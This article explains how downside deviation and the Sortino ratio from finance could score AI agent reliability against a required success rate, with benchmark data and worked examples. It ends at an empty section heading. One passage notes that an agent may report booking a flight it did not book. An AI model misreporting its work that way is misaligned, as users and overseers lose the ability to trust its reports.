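# Downside-deviation scoring for AI agent reliability: penalising only shortfalls below a required success rate

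## What does it mean for an AI agent to be reliable?

Downside-deviation scoring rates an AI agent's reliability by how far its success rate on each task falls below what its user requires. It squares each shortfall and ignores results above the requirement. The method comes from finance, where the Sortino ratio treats only returns below an investor's target as risk. Whether it suits agents depends on what reliability means for them and how their failures are distributed across tasks.

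Engineers already have a general definition of reliability. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission by Princeton University researchers to the US standards agency NIST, quotes an international standard under which a thing is reliable if it can "perform as required" and does not fail over a stated period and in stated conditions. By this definition, reliability depends on a requirement, but the usual score for an agent, its average success rate, does not include one.

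### Agents, tasks and runs

According to the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an AI agent is essentially a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them with some autonomy, using tools to reach particular goals. Most current agents consist of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, carries out the actions it chooses and returns the results to it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that an evaluation measures the model and the harness together. Changing the harness in effect creates a different agent, even if the model stays the same.

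A task is a job with defined inputs and a test of success. A grader, usually a program, applies the test, and it should check what the agent achieved, not what it reported. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked the flight, but the task succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare agents. SWE-Bench-Verified, for example, contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and automated tests check whether the agent's fix works.

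A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, also called a trial, an episode or a sample. It scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, unless the grader gives partial credit. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes capability, which is success on a single attempt, from reliability, which is consistent success over repeated attempts.

The distinction matters because runs of the same task often end differently. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it normally draws each token at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely token, so two runs should match exactly. In practice they diverge, because rounding errors in the arithmetic depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests into batches. The environment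 can also add variation through the timing and results of tool calls.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's success rate varies when it repeats the same tasks. They ran three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperatures, and each combination attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten passes, and temperature 0 did not remove the spread. A small difference in wording can lead to a different outcome. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, on a repair to the web framework Django, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then it planned to "search" for a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source in the other. In the first run it looked in a single file and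 put its patch where it broke the program, while in the second it looked through the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

Those models are modest by the standards of late 2026, but stronger ones vary too. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) compared five runs per task for five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Depending on the agent, 27% to 42% of the tasks changed result from run to run. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in web applications, one model's partial-credit scores on one task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 over three runs, although the testers reset the software to an identical state before each run. A different starting point cannot explain that gap, but timing during the run might.

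### Success rates and their spread

Since runs differ, we can describe an agent's performance on a task by its task success rate, p, which is the probability that it succeeds on that task. This rate is fixed for a given agent, task and grader, but nobody can observe it directly. Testers estimate it from the share of runs that succeeded, so seven successes in ten runs give an estimate of 0.7. The estimate can be far off when there are few runs. If an agent with a true rate of 0.2 is run five times, it will fail every run about a third of the time, and the tester will then record a rate of zero.

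The mean success rate is the average of the task success rates, with each task weighted by how often it occurs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example with two tasks. Task A makes up three quarters of the work, and the agent succeeds on it with probability 0.2. Task B makes up the remaining quarter, and the agent succeeds on it with probability 0.8. The mean success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. A benchmark with one copy of each task and equal weights would give 0.5, which would overstate the success rate for a user whose work is mostly task A.

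Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is in the original units. Task A's success rate is 0.15 below the mean and task B's is 0.45 above it, so the variance of the task success rates is 0.75 × 0.15² + 0.25 × 0.45² = 0.0675, and the standard deviation is about 0.26.

That figure describes variation between tasks. Runs of one and the same task vary as well, and where a run scores 1 or 0 the variance of its score is p(1 − p). This is zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and largest at p = 0.5, where the outcome is a coin toss. On task A it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. On task B it is 0.8 × 0.2, which is 0.16 again. If the user picks a job at random and runs it once, the variance of the result is the sum of the two parts:

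total variance = variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p) within tasks

0.2275 = 0.0675 + 0.16

The total variance of pass-or-fail scores always equals the mean times one minus the mean, in this case 0.35 × 0.65. Two agents with the same mean on the same mix of work therefore have the same total variance, however different they are to work with. To tell them apart, a user needs to know at least how that variance divides.

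### One mean, different agents

*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, five times on each of 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use. The mean success rate was 87.2%. The agent succeeded every time on 42 tasks, four times out of five on two tasks, and never on the other six, which accounted for 30 of its 32 failed runs. A user who saw only the mean might wrongly expect about one failure in eight on any task.

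An agent that succeeded 87.2% of the time on every one of the 50 tasks would have the same mean as Astra. When it failed, the user could try again, and the second attempt would usually work. Retrying barely helps with Astra, as allowing five attempts instead of one raised the share of tasks solved only from 87.2% to 88.0%. It makes more sense to give the six tasks Astra fails to a person or another system. As Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, that option exists only where failures fall on a fixed and identifiable set of tasks. If the observed shares stand in for the true rates, about 94% of Astra's total variance lies between tasks, compared with none for the hypothetical agent.

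Astra may still be able to do the six tasks it failed in all five runs. Five runs is a small number, and Anthropic warns that when a frontier model never succeeds over many runs, the most likely cause is a broken task. A user would want to check those six tasks before blaming the agent.

Results for other agents divide quite differently. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, on each of 32 coding scenarios. Besides their work on Terminal-Bench, Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark.

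| Source | Agent | Tasks | Runs of each | Always succeeded | Mixed | Never succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 50 | 5 | 42 | 2 | 6 |
| Sediqin and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87 | 5 | 12 | 12 | 63 |
| *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* | Small coding agent | 128 | 8 | 10 | 35 | 83 |
| *AgentLens* | GLM-5.1 | 32 | 5 | 15 | 16 | 1 |

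For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 78% of the variance in scores lay between tasks, and for the small coding agent about two thirds did. GLM-5.1 is the exception, with mixed results on half its scenarios. Yet its overall quality score hardly changed across the five repeats, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100. A steady average is thus poor evidence of steady behaviour on any particular task. GLM-5.1 is probably not typical, since its testers picked it for being unstable enough to expose variation. The counts in the table are also rough. When Sediqin and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 of the 87 tasks, 46% of them moved between pass, partial credit and fail, compared with 25% in the larger set.

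The same contrast appears in plain question answering. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice, compares two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did better on some questions than on others. On formal logic questions, their performance varied less between questions and more between repeated answers to the same question.

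Variation between runs is a separate problem. An agent that succeeds on a task three times in four will succeed on three runs in a row only 42% of the time. Benchmarks report this quantity as pass^k, with k = 3. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* states that an agent with a 70% success rate on a task does not do that task reliably. The user cannot predict which run will fail, whereas with Astra the user can predict which task will. In both cases, the problem is that the success rate on some task is lower than the user can accept.

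### Should every deviation count?

Variance is a poor measure of that complaint because it counts a distance above the mean as much as an equal distance below it. In the two-task example, three quarters of the variance between tasks comes from task B, the one the agent does well, because B lies further from the mean. The variance between runs is 0.16 for both the task that usually fails and the task that usually succeeds. Someone who has to plan staff time around an agent may still want to count all of this variation, since surprises in either direction upset a plan. A user deciding whether to hand over a job is concerned only with whether the agent succeeds often enough.

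Defining "often enough" requires a floor, the lowest task success rate the user will accept. A shortfall is how far a task's success rate falls below that floor. The floor depends on the work. Someone who reads every draft before it goes out can accept a rate that would be too risky for payments nobody reviews. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* suggests that 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant under human supervision but inadequate for full automation. This raises the question of whether a reliability figure should count all variation or only shortfalls.

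The choice of floor changes how the two agents with a mean of 87.2% compare. With a floor of 80%, Astra falls short on six tasks and the imaginary agent on none. With a floor of 90%, Astra falls short on eight tasks and the imaginary agent on all 50. Counting the tasks below the 90% floor would rank the imaginary agent far behind Astra, but each of its shortfalls is under three percentage points, while six of Astra's are 90 points. Whether the ranking is right depends on how much the size of a shortfall matters to the user.

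## How does the Sortino ratio measure shortfall below a target?

An investment's return is its gain or loss over a period, as a percentage of its starting value. An investor who needs 8% a year falls short with a return of 7% and also with a return of −5%, and has to decide how much worse the second is. One way to do this is to square each shortfall, as the Sortino ratio does. This ratio is a modified version of the Sharpe ratio, the most common measure of how much return an investor gets for the risk taken.

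### The Sharpe ratio

The economist William Sharpe introduced his ratio in 1966. As Kidd (2011), in *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, explains, it divides an investment's average gain over a safe alternative by the standard deviation of its returns:

Sharpe ratio = (mean return − risk-free rate) / standard deviation

The risk-free rate is what the investor could have earned without taking any risk, for instance on short-term government debt. A higher ratio means more reward for each unit of variation.

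*Sortino* (2016), a paper by Thomas Rollinger and Scott Hoffman of the hedge fund Red Rock Capital, gives the example of an investment with annual returns of 17%, 15%, 23%, −5%, 12%, 9%, 13% and −4%. The mean return is 10%. The squared distances from the mean add up to 678, so the variance is 678 / 8 = 84.75 and the standard deviation is about 9.2%. With a risk-free rate of zero, the Sharpe ratio is 10 / 9.2, or about 1.09.

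Suppose the best year's return had been 63% instead of 23%, with the other seven years unchanged. The mean rises to 15%, but the standard deviation more than doubles, to 19.7%, and the Sharpe ratio drops to 0.76. The second record gets a lower score even though its only difference is a higher return in one year. Rollinger and Hoffman point out that for investments with occasional very large gains, an analyst can raise the Sharpe ratio by deleting the best returns, a result they call nonsensical.

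The same effect can occur with real shares. In *Volatility* (2026), Estrada recalls that shares in the software company Oracle had an annual standard deviation of 91.7% between 1995 and 2004, mostly because they returned 289.8% in 1999, a gain few shareholders would have considered a risk.

### From disaster levels to semivariance

The idea of counting only bad results is older than the Sharpe ratio. In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed that investors name a disaster level and choose the portfolio least likely to end below it. In *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, Chiu, Wong and Li (2012) credit this "safety-first" principle with starting the risk management of disastrous events.

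To apply the principle exactly, an investor needs the probability of every possible return. Roy worked with less. According to Browne, in *The Risks and Rewards of Minimizing Shortfall Probability*, he used Chebyshev's inequality, a theorem that limits how often any quantity can stray far from its mean. Whatever the distribution, the chance of a result at least k standard deviations away from the mean is no more than 1/k². If the disaster level lies k standard deviations below the mean, the chance of disaster is therefore at most 1/k², and the investor can reduce that limit by making k as large as possible:

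k = (mean return − disaster level) / standard deviation

This is the Sharpe ratio with a disaster level in place of the risk-free rate. The limit on the chance of disaster can be very loose. For the eight returns above and a disaster level of zero, k is 1.09 and the chance of a loss is at most 85%, but the investment lost money in two of the eight years. Roy was concerned with shortfalls, but his shortcut uses the standard deviation, which rises with large gains as well as large losses. His principle also counts a return one point below the disaster level as just as bad as one 50 points below it.

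Harry Markowitz, who founded modern portfolio theory in the 1950s, measured risk by the variance of returns. His 1959 book also had a chapter on semivariance, the average squared shortfall below a chosen point. Estrada (2007), in *Mean-Semivariance Optimization*, quotes him as saying there that semivariance tends to "produce better portfolios" than variance. Markowitz still used variance, for reasons of "cost, convenience, and familiarity". Computers of the time took two to four times as long to find the best portfolios by semivariance as by variance.

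The inconvenience arose because the years that count towards semivariance depend on the portfolio. Estrada shows this with two stock indices, the American S&P 500 and the Japanese Nikkei 225. In 1997 the S&P gained 31.0% and the Nikkei lost 21.2%. A portfolio with 80% in the S&P and 20% in the Nikkei gained 20.6% that year, so with a benchmark of zero the year adds nothing to its semivariance. A portfolio with 10% in the S&P and 90% in the Nikkei lost 16.0%, so the year does add to its semivariance. An investor can work out the variance of any mix from the two indices' variances and their covariance, which measures how they move together, but has to go back to the yearly returns to work out the semivariance of each mix.

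Computers have since removed most of this difficulty. The textbook section *Downside risk portfolios* frames the search for the best semivariance portfolio as a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that software can solve exactly. When Markowitz received the Nobel prize in 1990, he again called semivariance "more plausible" than variance as a measure of risk.

### One family of shortfall measures

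Roy counted how often returns fall short, and Markowitz averaged the squares of the shortfalls. In 1977 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn put both into one formula. Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980), in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, give it as

risk = ∫ (t − x)^α dF(x), for x from −∞ to t

where t is the target, x is a return and F(x) is the probability of a return no higher than x. The formula raises each shortfall to the power α and weights it by its probability. Finance now calls the result the lower partial moment of order α. For a record of past returns, the calculation is a plain average over all periods:

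lower partial moment of order α = average of max(0, target − return)^α

Here max(0, target − return) is the shortfall, which is zero when the return meets or exceeds the target. By convention, order 0 counts each period below the target as 1 and every other period as 0, so it equals the share of periods below the target, which Roy wanted to minimise. Order 1 is the average shortfall, and order 2 is the semivariance measured from the target. The square root of order 2 is the downside deviation (DD), which is again in percentage points.

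The choice of order can reverse a ranking. The table compares three investments over eight years with a target of zero. The first is the record above, and the other two are invented examples whose losses also total nine percentage points.

| Losing years | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5% and −4% | 0.25 | 1.125 | 5.125 | 2.26 |
| −9% once | 0.125 | 1.125 | 10.125 | 3.18 |
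| −1.5% six times | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.688 | 1.30 |

The record with a single 9% loss is the safest of the three under order 0 and the riskiest under order 2. Order 1 scores all three the same. Laughhunn and colleagues explain that an order below 1 suits someone who cares mainly about whether they miss the target, not by how much, while an order above 1 suits someone who finds small misses fairly harmless compared with large ones. Fishburn linked these attitudes to a utility function, a formula for how much a person values each result.

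Fishburn's model ranks one investment above another if its mean return is at least as high and its risk is at least as low, with at least one of the two strictly better. If one investment has both the higher mean return and the higher risk, the model does not rank them.

Semivariance also has a theoretical advantage over variance. One investment stochastically dominates another, in the second degree, if every investor who likes higher returns and dislikes risk would find it at least as good. A sound measure should not favour the dominated investment. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999), in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, note that rankings by mean and variance can fail this test. The record with the 63% year dominates the original, but its variance is more than four times as large, so such a ranking can favour the original. R. B. Porter proved in 1974 that rankings by mean and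 semivariance pass the test if shortfalls are measured from a fixed target. In the example, the extra gain leaves the semivariance unchanged at 5.125.

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński measure shortfalls from the mean. They argue that if an investor already judges investments by their mean return, the measure of risk should cover every result below that mean. They prove that this approach passes the test too, as long as the investor subtracts no more than the semideviation (the square root of semivariance) from the mean return. Their argument is weaker for someone with an outside requirement. A pension fund that must earn 8% to pay its pensioners is short of money at 7%, whatever its average return has been.

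### The Sortino ratio, step by step

Frank Sortino, of the Pension Research Institute, turned the downside deviation into a measure of investment performance. In Rollinger and Hoffman's account, the first reference to the ratio appeared in a magazine for financial executives in August 1980, and the first calculation followed in September 1981. Sortino credited Brian Rom, of the firm Investment Technologies, with the idea of naming it after him. The formulas are:

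DD = square root of the average of max(0, target − return)²

Sortino ratio = (mean return − target) / DD

Kidd (2012), in *The Sortino Ratio*, explains that the ratio modifies the Sharpe ratio by replacing the risk-free rate in the numerator with the investor's target, and the standard deviation in the denominator with the downside deviation. Sortino first called the target the minimum acceptable return and later the desired target return. It can be a fixed figure, the return on a market index, or zero for an investor who wants to avoid any loss.

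Rollinger and Hoffman set a target of zero for their eight annual returns, then find each year's shortfall and square it.

| Year | Return (%) | Shortfall below 0% | Squared shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −5 | 5 | 25 |
| 5 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −4 | 4 | 16 |

The squares add up to 41. Dividing by all eight years gives 5.125, and the square root of that is a DD of about 2.26%. The mean return is 10 points above the target, so the Sortino ratio is 10 / 2.26, or about 4.4. If the best year had returned 63%, DD would still be 2.26% and the Sortino ratio would rise to 6.6, whereas the Sharpe ratio would fall.

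The result depends on the target. If a pension fund needs 8% a year, the same two years fall short by 13 and 12 points. DD rises to 6.26%, the mean is only two points above the target, and the ratio drops from 4.4 to 0.32. Raising the target lowers the numerator and raises the denominator, so ratios with different targets are not comparable. Kidd reports that some analysts use the risk-free rate as a common target for all funds. Sortino and Lee Price objected in 1994 that this makes the ratio less useful for judging progress towards an investor's goal, and they suggested using the average annual return of a market index for broad comparisons.

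The ratio can also mislead if the mean return is below the target. Suppose one investment returns −5% in each of two years and another returns −15% and then 5%. Both have a mean of −5%. With a target of zero, the steady investment has a DD of 5% and a ratio of −1, and the erratic one has a DD of 10.6% and a ratio of −0.47. The riskier investment gets the higher ratio because dividing a negative number by a larger DD brings it closer to zero. Negative Sharpe ratios have the same defect, and Kidd calls them uninformative. If no return falls below the target, DD is zero and the ratio is undefined. DD alone avoids both problems, since it can always be calculated and a larger value always means larger shortfalls.

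### Two common errors

Rollinger and Hoffman wrote their paper because they saw people calculate downside deviation incorrectly "more often than not", both in publications and in trading software. One error is to drop the periods above the target from the average. The other is to measure distances from a mean instead of from the target. The version they meet most often commits both at once, because it takes the standard deviation of the negative returns alone. Applied to their eight returns, the different calculations give very different answers:

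| Calculation | Years in the average | Measured from | Result (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downside deviation | 8 | target, 0% | 2.26 | 4.4 |
| Years above target dropped | 2 | target, 0% | 4.53 | 2.2 |
| Shortfalls below the overall mean | 8 | mean, 10% | 7.26 | 1.4 |
| Standard deviation of the losses | 2 | mean of the losses, −4.5% | 0.50 | 20 |

The last calculation makes the investment look more than four times as good as it is. The standard deviation of −5 and −4 is small because it reflects only the gap between the two losses. Losses of 50% and 49% would give the same standard deviation of 0.50%.

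Two short streams of returns, both measured against a target of zero, show what each error hides. The first is 0%, 0%, 0% and −10%, and the second is −10% four times.

| Returns (%) | DD | DD with years at or above target dropped | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, −10 | 5 | 10 | 4.33 |
| −10, −10, −10, −10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Dropping the years that met the target hides how often the investment fell short. Both streams then score 10, although one lost money in a single year and the other in every year. The error can also give a worse record a better score. If one of the zeros in the first stream becomes −1%, the correct DD rises slightly, from 5 to 5.02. The incorrect version falls from 10 to 7.1, because the small loss enters the average and pulls it down.

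Measuring deviation from the mean doesn't show how bad the returns are. The second stream's returns never vary, so its standard deviation is zero and it looks perfectly safe.

Shortfalls from the mean are a legitimate measure, and Ogryczak and Ruszczyński's models identify a uniformly bad investment by its low mean return. But presenting them as shortfalls from a target is misleading, and inconsistent terminology makes this easy to do. Kidd uses "semideviation" for distances below the mean and "downside deviation" for distances below a target, while Estrada uses "semideviation" for distances below any benchmark, so a reader comparing published figures has to check the formula.

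### How much difference it makes

Even a correctly calculated DD ignores how far returns rise above the target, which in finance can be informative. Kidd warns that large gains also come from taking risks, and that the same strategy might later produce equally large losses. Sortino made a similar point: "Just because nothing bad happened doesn't mean you didn't take any risk." He also thought that past returns alone understate the danger, and preferred to estimate the full range of returns that could have occurred.

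For many investments, the choice between standard deviation and downside deviation hardly matters. Estrada's 2026 article ranks 47 national stock markets and 65 industries by the standard deviation of their monthly returns and by their downside deviation from a target of zero. The rank correlation is 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation between the standard deviation ranking and a ranking by the share of losing months, the order 0 measure, is lower, at 0.66. Estrada concludes that standard deviation is a good stand-in for the downside measures and has the advantage that everyone knows it, but does not defend it as the better measure of risk.

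The close match probably arises because monthly index returns are spread almost evenly around a mean close to the target. If the spread is even and the target equals the mean, the semivariance is exactly half the variance, so the two measures rank investments in the same order. The British market in Estrada's data gained about 9% a year with a standard deviation of 21%, or roughly 0.7% and 6% a month, so a target of zero lies very near the middle of the distribution. Each index also averages many companies. Returns on a single share such as Oracle can be far more lopsided, as can an agent's success rates, like those of GPT-6 Astra on the desktop tasks.

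## How would the same score be computed for an agent?

For an agent, the task success rate takes the place of an investment's yearly return, and the floor takes the place of the investor's target. The calculation has six steps:

1. List the tasks the agent will do and give each a weight equal to its share of the work, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Run the agent K times on each task, starting from the same state each time.
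3. Estimate each task success rate, p, as the share of the K runs that succeeded.
4. Subtract each p from the floor, τ, and replace any negative result with zero. This is the shortfall.
5. Square each shortfall, multiply it by the task's weight and add up the results.
6. Take the square root.

As a formula:

DD = square root of the sum over all tasks of weight × max(0, τ − p)²

The result is in the same units as the success rates. It is zero if every task meets the floor τ, and it equals τ if the agent never succeeds.

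Suppose agent A has ten equally common tasks, and its user requires a success rate of 0.80 on each. A tester runs each task 30 times.

| Tasks | Successes in 30 runs | Estimated p | Shortfall below 0.80 | Squared shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 15 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Each of the other nine | 25 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum is 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009, so DD is √0.009 ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5 percentage points. As in finance, the average has to include the zeros.

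No published agent score appears to have exactly this form, so it still needs testing. Its inputs are already common. Sediqin and colleagues and Rabanser and colleagues both estimate a success rate for each task from repeated runs. Other researchers have borrowed different measures from finance. *StockBench* (2025) gives language models $100,000 to trade with and reports a Sortino ratio, but for their investment returns. *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance* (2024) adapts the Sharpe ratio, using a model's average score across differently worded instructions as the return and the standard deviation across wordings as the risk. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) ranks models by stochastic dominance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) is perhaps the closest to the score described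 here. It reports an agent's worst result and its conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst fraction of cases, and neither measure needs a floor.

### Weights and failed runs

The task weights can change the result a lot. In Milletarì and Kundu's two-task example, only the common task, with a success rate of 0.2, falls below the floor of 0.80. It makes up three quarters of the work, so DD is √(0.75 × 0.60²) = 0.52. Equal weights would give 0.42. Milletarì and Kundu point out that extra runs cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

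The tester also has to decide which runs to count. Sediqin and colleagues leave out runs that failed because the account ran out of credit or the test environment crashed, so their figures measure only the agent. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of computer infrastructure repairs, scores a missing attempt as zero. A developer comparing models has good reason to exclude crashes, but a user who needs the job done should probably include them if they would also happen in daily use.

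### Four agents with the same mean

The next table adds three agents to A. Each has ten equally common tasks and a mean success rate of 0.80.

| Agent | Task success rates | DD, floor 0.80 | DD, floor 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one at 0.50, nine at 0.83 | 0.095 | 0.141 |
| B | two at 1.00, eight at 0.75 | 0.045 | 0.134 |
| C | all at 0.80 | 0 | 0.100 |
| D | eight at 1.00, two at 0 | 0.358 | 0.402 |

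Among agents with a mean of 0.80, C has the lowest possible DD and D the highest, at any floor. This is because DD squares each shortfall. If a task below the floor loses ten points of success rate and a better task gains ten, the first task's squared shortfall grows by more than the second's can shrink, so DD rises. In general, DD is at least the shortfall of the mean, max(0, τ − mean), and at most τ × √(1 − mean).

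With a mean success rate of 87.2% and a floor of 0.90, DD must lie between 0.028 and 0.322. GPT-6 Astra's observed success rates on the desktop tasks give 0.312, near the upper limit. The imaginary agent that succeeds 87.2% of the time on every task has the minimum, 0.028. DD therefore strongly favours the imaginary agent, whereas the count of tasks below the floor favoured Astra, which had eight compared with the imaginary agent's 50.

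### Why single pass-or-fail runs add nothing

These differences appear only because the calculation applies the floor to success rates. It might seem simpler to treat each run as one observation, as the Sortino ratio treats each year. But a successful run scores 1 and has no shortfall, while a failed run scores 0 and falls short by the whole floor. A share (1 − mean) of the runs fail, so

DD² = (1 − mean) × τ²

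DD = τ × √(1 − mean)

The floor is now a constant multiplier. Whatever its value, the agent with the higher mean success rate gets the lower DD, so DD ranks agents in the same order as mean success. With a floor of 0.80, all four agents score 0.80 × √0.20 = 0.358.

Changing the exponent would not help, because every failed run has the same shortfall. The Sortino ratio would not help either, because on single runs it also rises whenever the mean rises. The total variance of pass-or-fail scores also depends only on the mean.

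Repeating the tasks solves the problem only if the tester averages the runs of each task before applying the floor. Milletarì and Kundu give the general rule that any score other than a simple average should be calculated for each task and then averaged over tasks. Pooling the runs from all tasks before applying the floor also hides the differences between the agents. All four have a pooled success rate of 0.80, so with a floor of 0.90 they would all score 0.10.

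A benchmark that runs each task once cannot provide DD either, because every estimated success rate is then 0 or 1. Even with several runs per task, chance errors in the estimates inflate the score. Of the four agents, single runs give the correct score only for D, because its true success rates are all 0 or 1.

### Graded results

A single run is more informative if the grader gives partial credit. Khanal and colleagues divide each task into weighted subtasks. For example, an agent repairing slow database code earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a fix that reduces the number of queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests.

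An agent that finds the cause and reduces the queries on every run, but does nothing else, always scores 0.60. With a floor of 0.80, its DD over runs is 0.20. A second agent scores 1.0 on half its runs, but on the other half it only keeps the data intact and scores 0.20. Its average is also 0.60, but its DD is √(0.5 × 0.60²) = 0.42. Pass-or-fail grading would instead rank the second agent higher, because it finishes the job on half its runs while the first never does.

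A floor on graded scores therefore means something different from a floor on success rates. Gao and colleagues score each repair by the weighted share of checks it passes. The strongest of their 18 combinations of model and harness averaged 89.2% but completed only 77.8% of its attempts perfectly. It would meet an 85% floor on graded scores but miss the same floor on success rates. Someone who has no use for a half-finished repair should set the floor on complete successes.

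Partial credit can also go to failed work. Zhang and colleagues examined the original grader of ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which agents collect and clean trade records, and found that it gave 0.648 to an empty data file with tidy accompanying information and a tidy log. It gave 0.987 to both correct and invented records. With a floor of 0.60, the empty file would have no shortfall.

### Tasks, customers or weeks

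The same calculation works for anything with its own success rate, such as a customer group or a week. Agent A's ten success rates could belong to ten customer groups, one of which gets a wrong answer half the time.

However, averaging within a group hides the differences inside it. If D does all ten tasks every week, it succeeds on 80% of them each time, so its weekly DD at a floor of 0.80 is zero, the same as C's. Suppose instead that its user sorts the tasks into five pairs. If each failing task is paired with one that always works, two of the five pairs have a success rate of 0.50 and DD is 0.19. If the two failing tasks are paired with each other, DD is 0.358 again. Merging groups can lower DD or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

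Milletarì and Kundu's tests of the language model Qwen-3.8-27b provide a real example. They ran the model on about 100 tasks in each of five business settings, before and after further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs. The shortfalls below use a floor of 0.60.

| Setting | Success rate before | Success rate after | Shortfall before | Shortfall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
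| Booking | 0.534 | 0.627 | 0.066 | 0 |
| Car insurance | 0.479 | 0.565 | 0.121 | 0.035 |
| Consulting | 0.457 | 0.545 | 0.143 | 0.055 |
| Retail | 0.640 | 0.679 | 0 | 0 |
| Banking support | 0.479 | 0.624 | 0.121 | 0 |

With equal weights, the mean rises from 0.518 to 0.608 and DD across settings falls from 0.104 to 0.029. The new mean is above the floor, but DD is not zero because two settings are still below it. A DD calculated by setting also cannot reflect declines on individual tasks. In banking support, where the average improved most, the observed success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks, though some of those falls are probably due to chance.

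### Tracing a shortfall to its source

If a user divides the work into groups, DD² for the whole is the weighted average of DD² for the groups:

DD² = sum over groups of (group's share of the work × group's DD²)

Economists have used this property to study poverty since *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures* (Thorbecke, Foster and Greer, 1984) introduced an index of the same form. For each person below the poverty line, the index divides the income shortfall by the line and raises the result to a power. It then averages these values over the whole population, counting everyone above the line as zero. With a power of 2, the index equals DD² divided by τ². *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures* (Foster, Greer and Thorbecke, 2010) reports that Nick Kiefer, after listening to a talk at Cornell University, pointed out that the index resembles a measure of downside risk in finance.

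The index came out of work on food poverty in Kenya, where the government had almost no information on how many poor households there were or where they lived. The leading measure at the time, by the economist Amartya Sen, weighted each person's shortfall by their rank among the poor. Each weight depended on other people's incomes, so researchers could not split the total by region. Sen's measure can even rise when poverty falls in one region and stays the same everywhere else. This cannot happen with the squared index or DD, so a repair that reduces DD for one group of tasks and leaves it unchanged for the others always improves the overall score.

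For agent A with a floor of 0.90, DD² is 0.020. The weak task contributes 0.1 × 0.40² = 0.016 and the other nine contribute 0.004, so a tenth of the work accounts for 80% of the total. For Qwen, consulting accounts for 38% of the squared shortfall before the extra training and 71% after it. These shares have to be calculated from DD² because the tasks' weighted shortfalls don't sum to DD. For A, they sum to 0.10, while DD is 0.141.

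A group's contribution depends on its size as well as on how badly it does. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, gives an example from Georgia in 2003. The poverty rate was 44.4% in the region of Kvemo Kartli and 20.9% in the capital, Tbilisi, but slightly more of the country's poor lived in Tbilisi because its population was more than twice as large. Similarly, a task that makes up 60% of an agent's work and falls short by 0.20 contributes 0.024 to DD², whereas one that makes up 10% and falls short by 0.40 contributes 0.016. A developer with time to fix only one might do better to choose the more common task, even though its shortfall is smaller.

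Foster and colleagues also split their index by how common, how deep and how unequal the shortfalls are. For an agent, the formula becomes:

DD² = share of work below the floor × (average shortfall there² + variance of the shortfalls there)

With a floor of 0.90, A and C both fall short on all ten tasks, by an average of 0.10. C's shortfalls are all equal, so its DD² is 0.01. A's shortfalls vary, and their variance adds 0.01, which brings its DD² to 0.02. D falls short on only a fifth of its work, but by 0.90 each time, so its DD² is 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.162.

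### Why report the deviation and not the ratio

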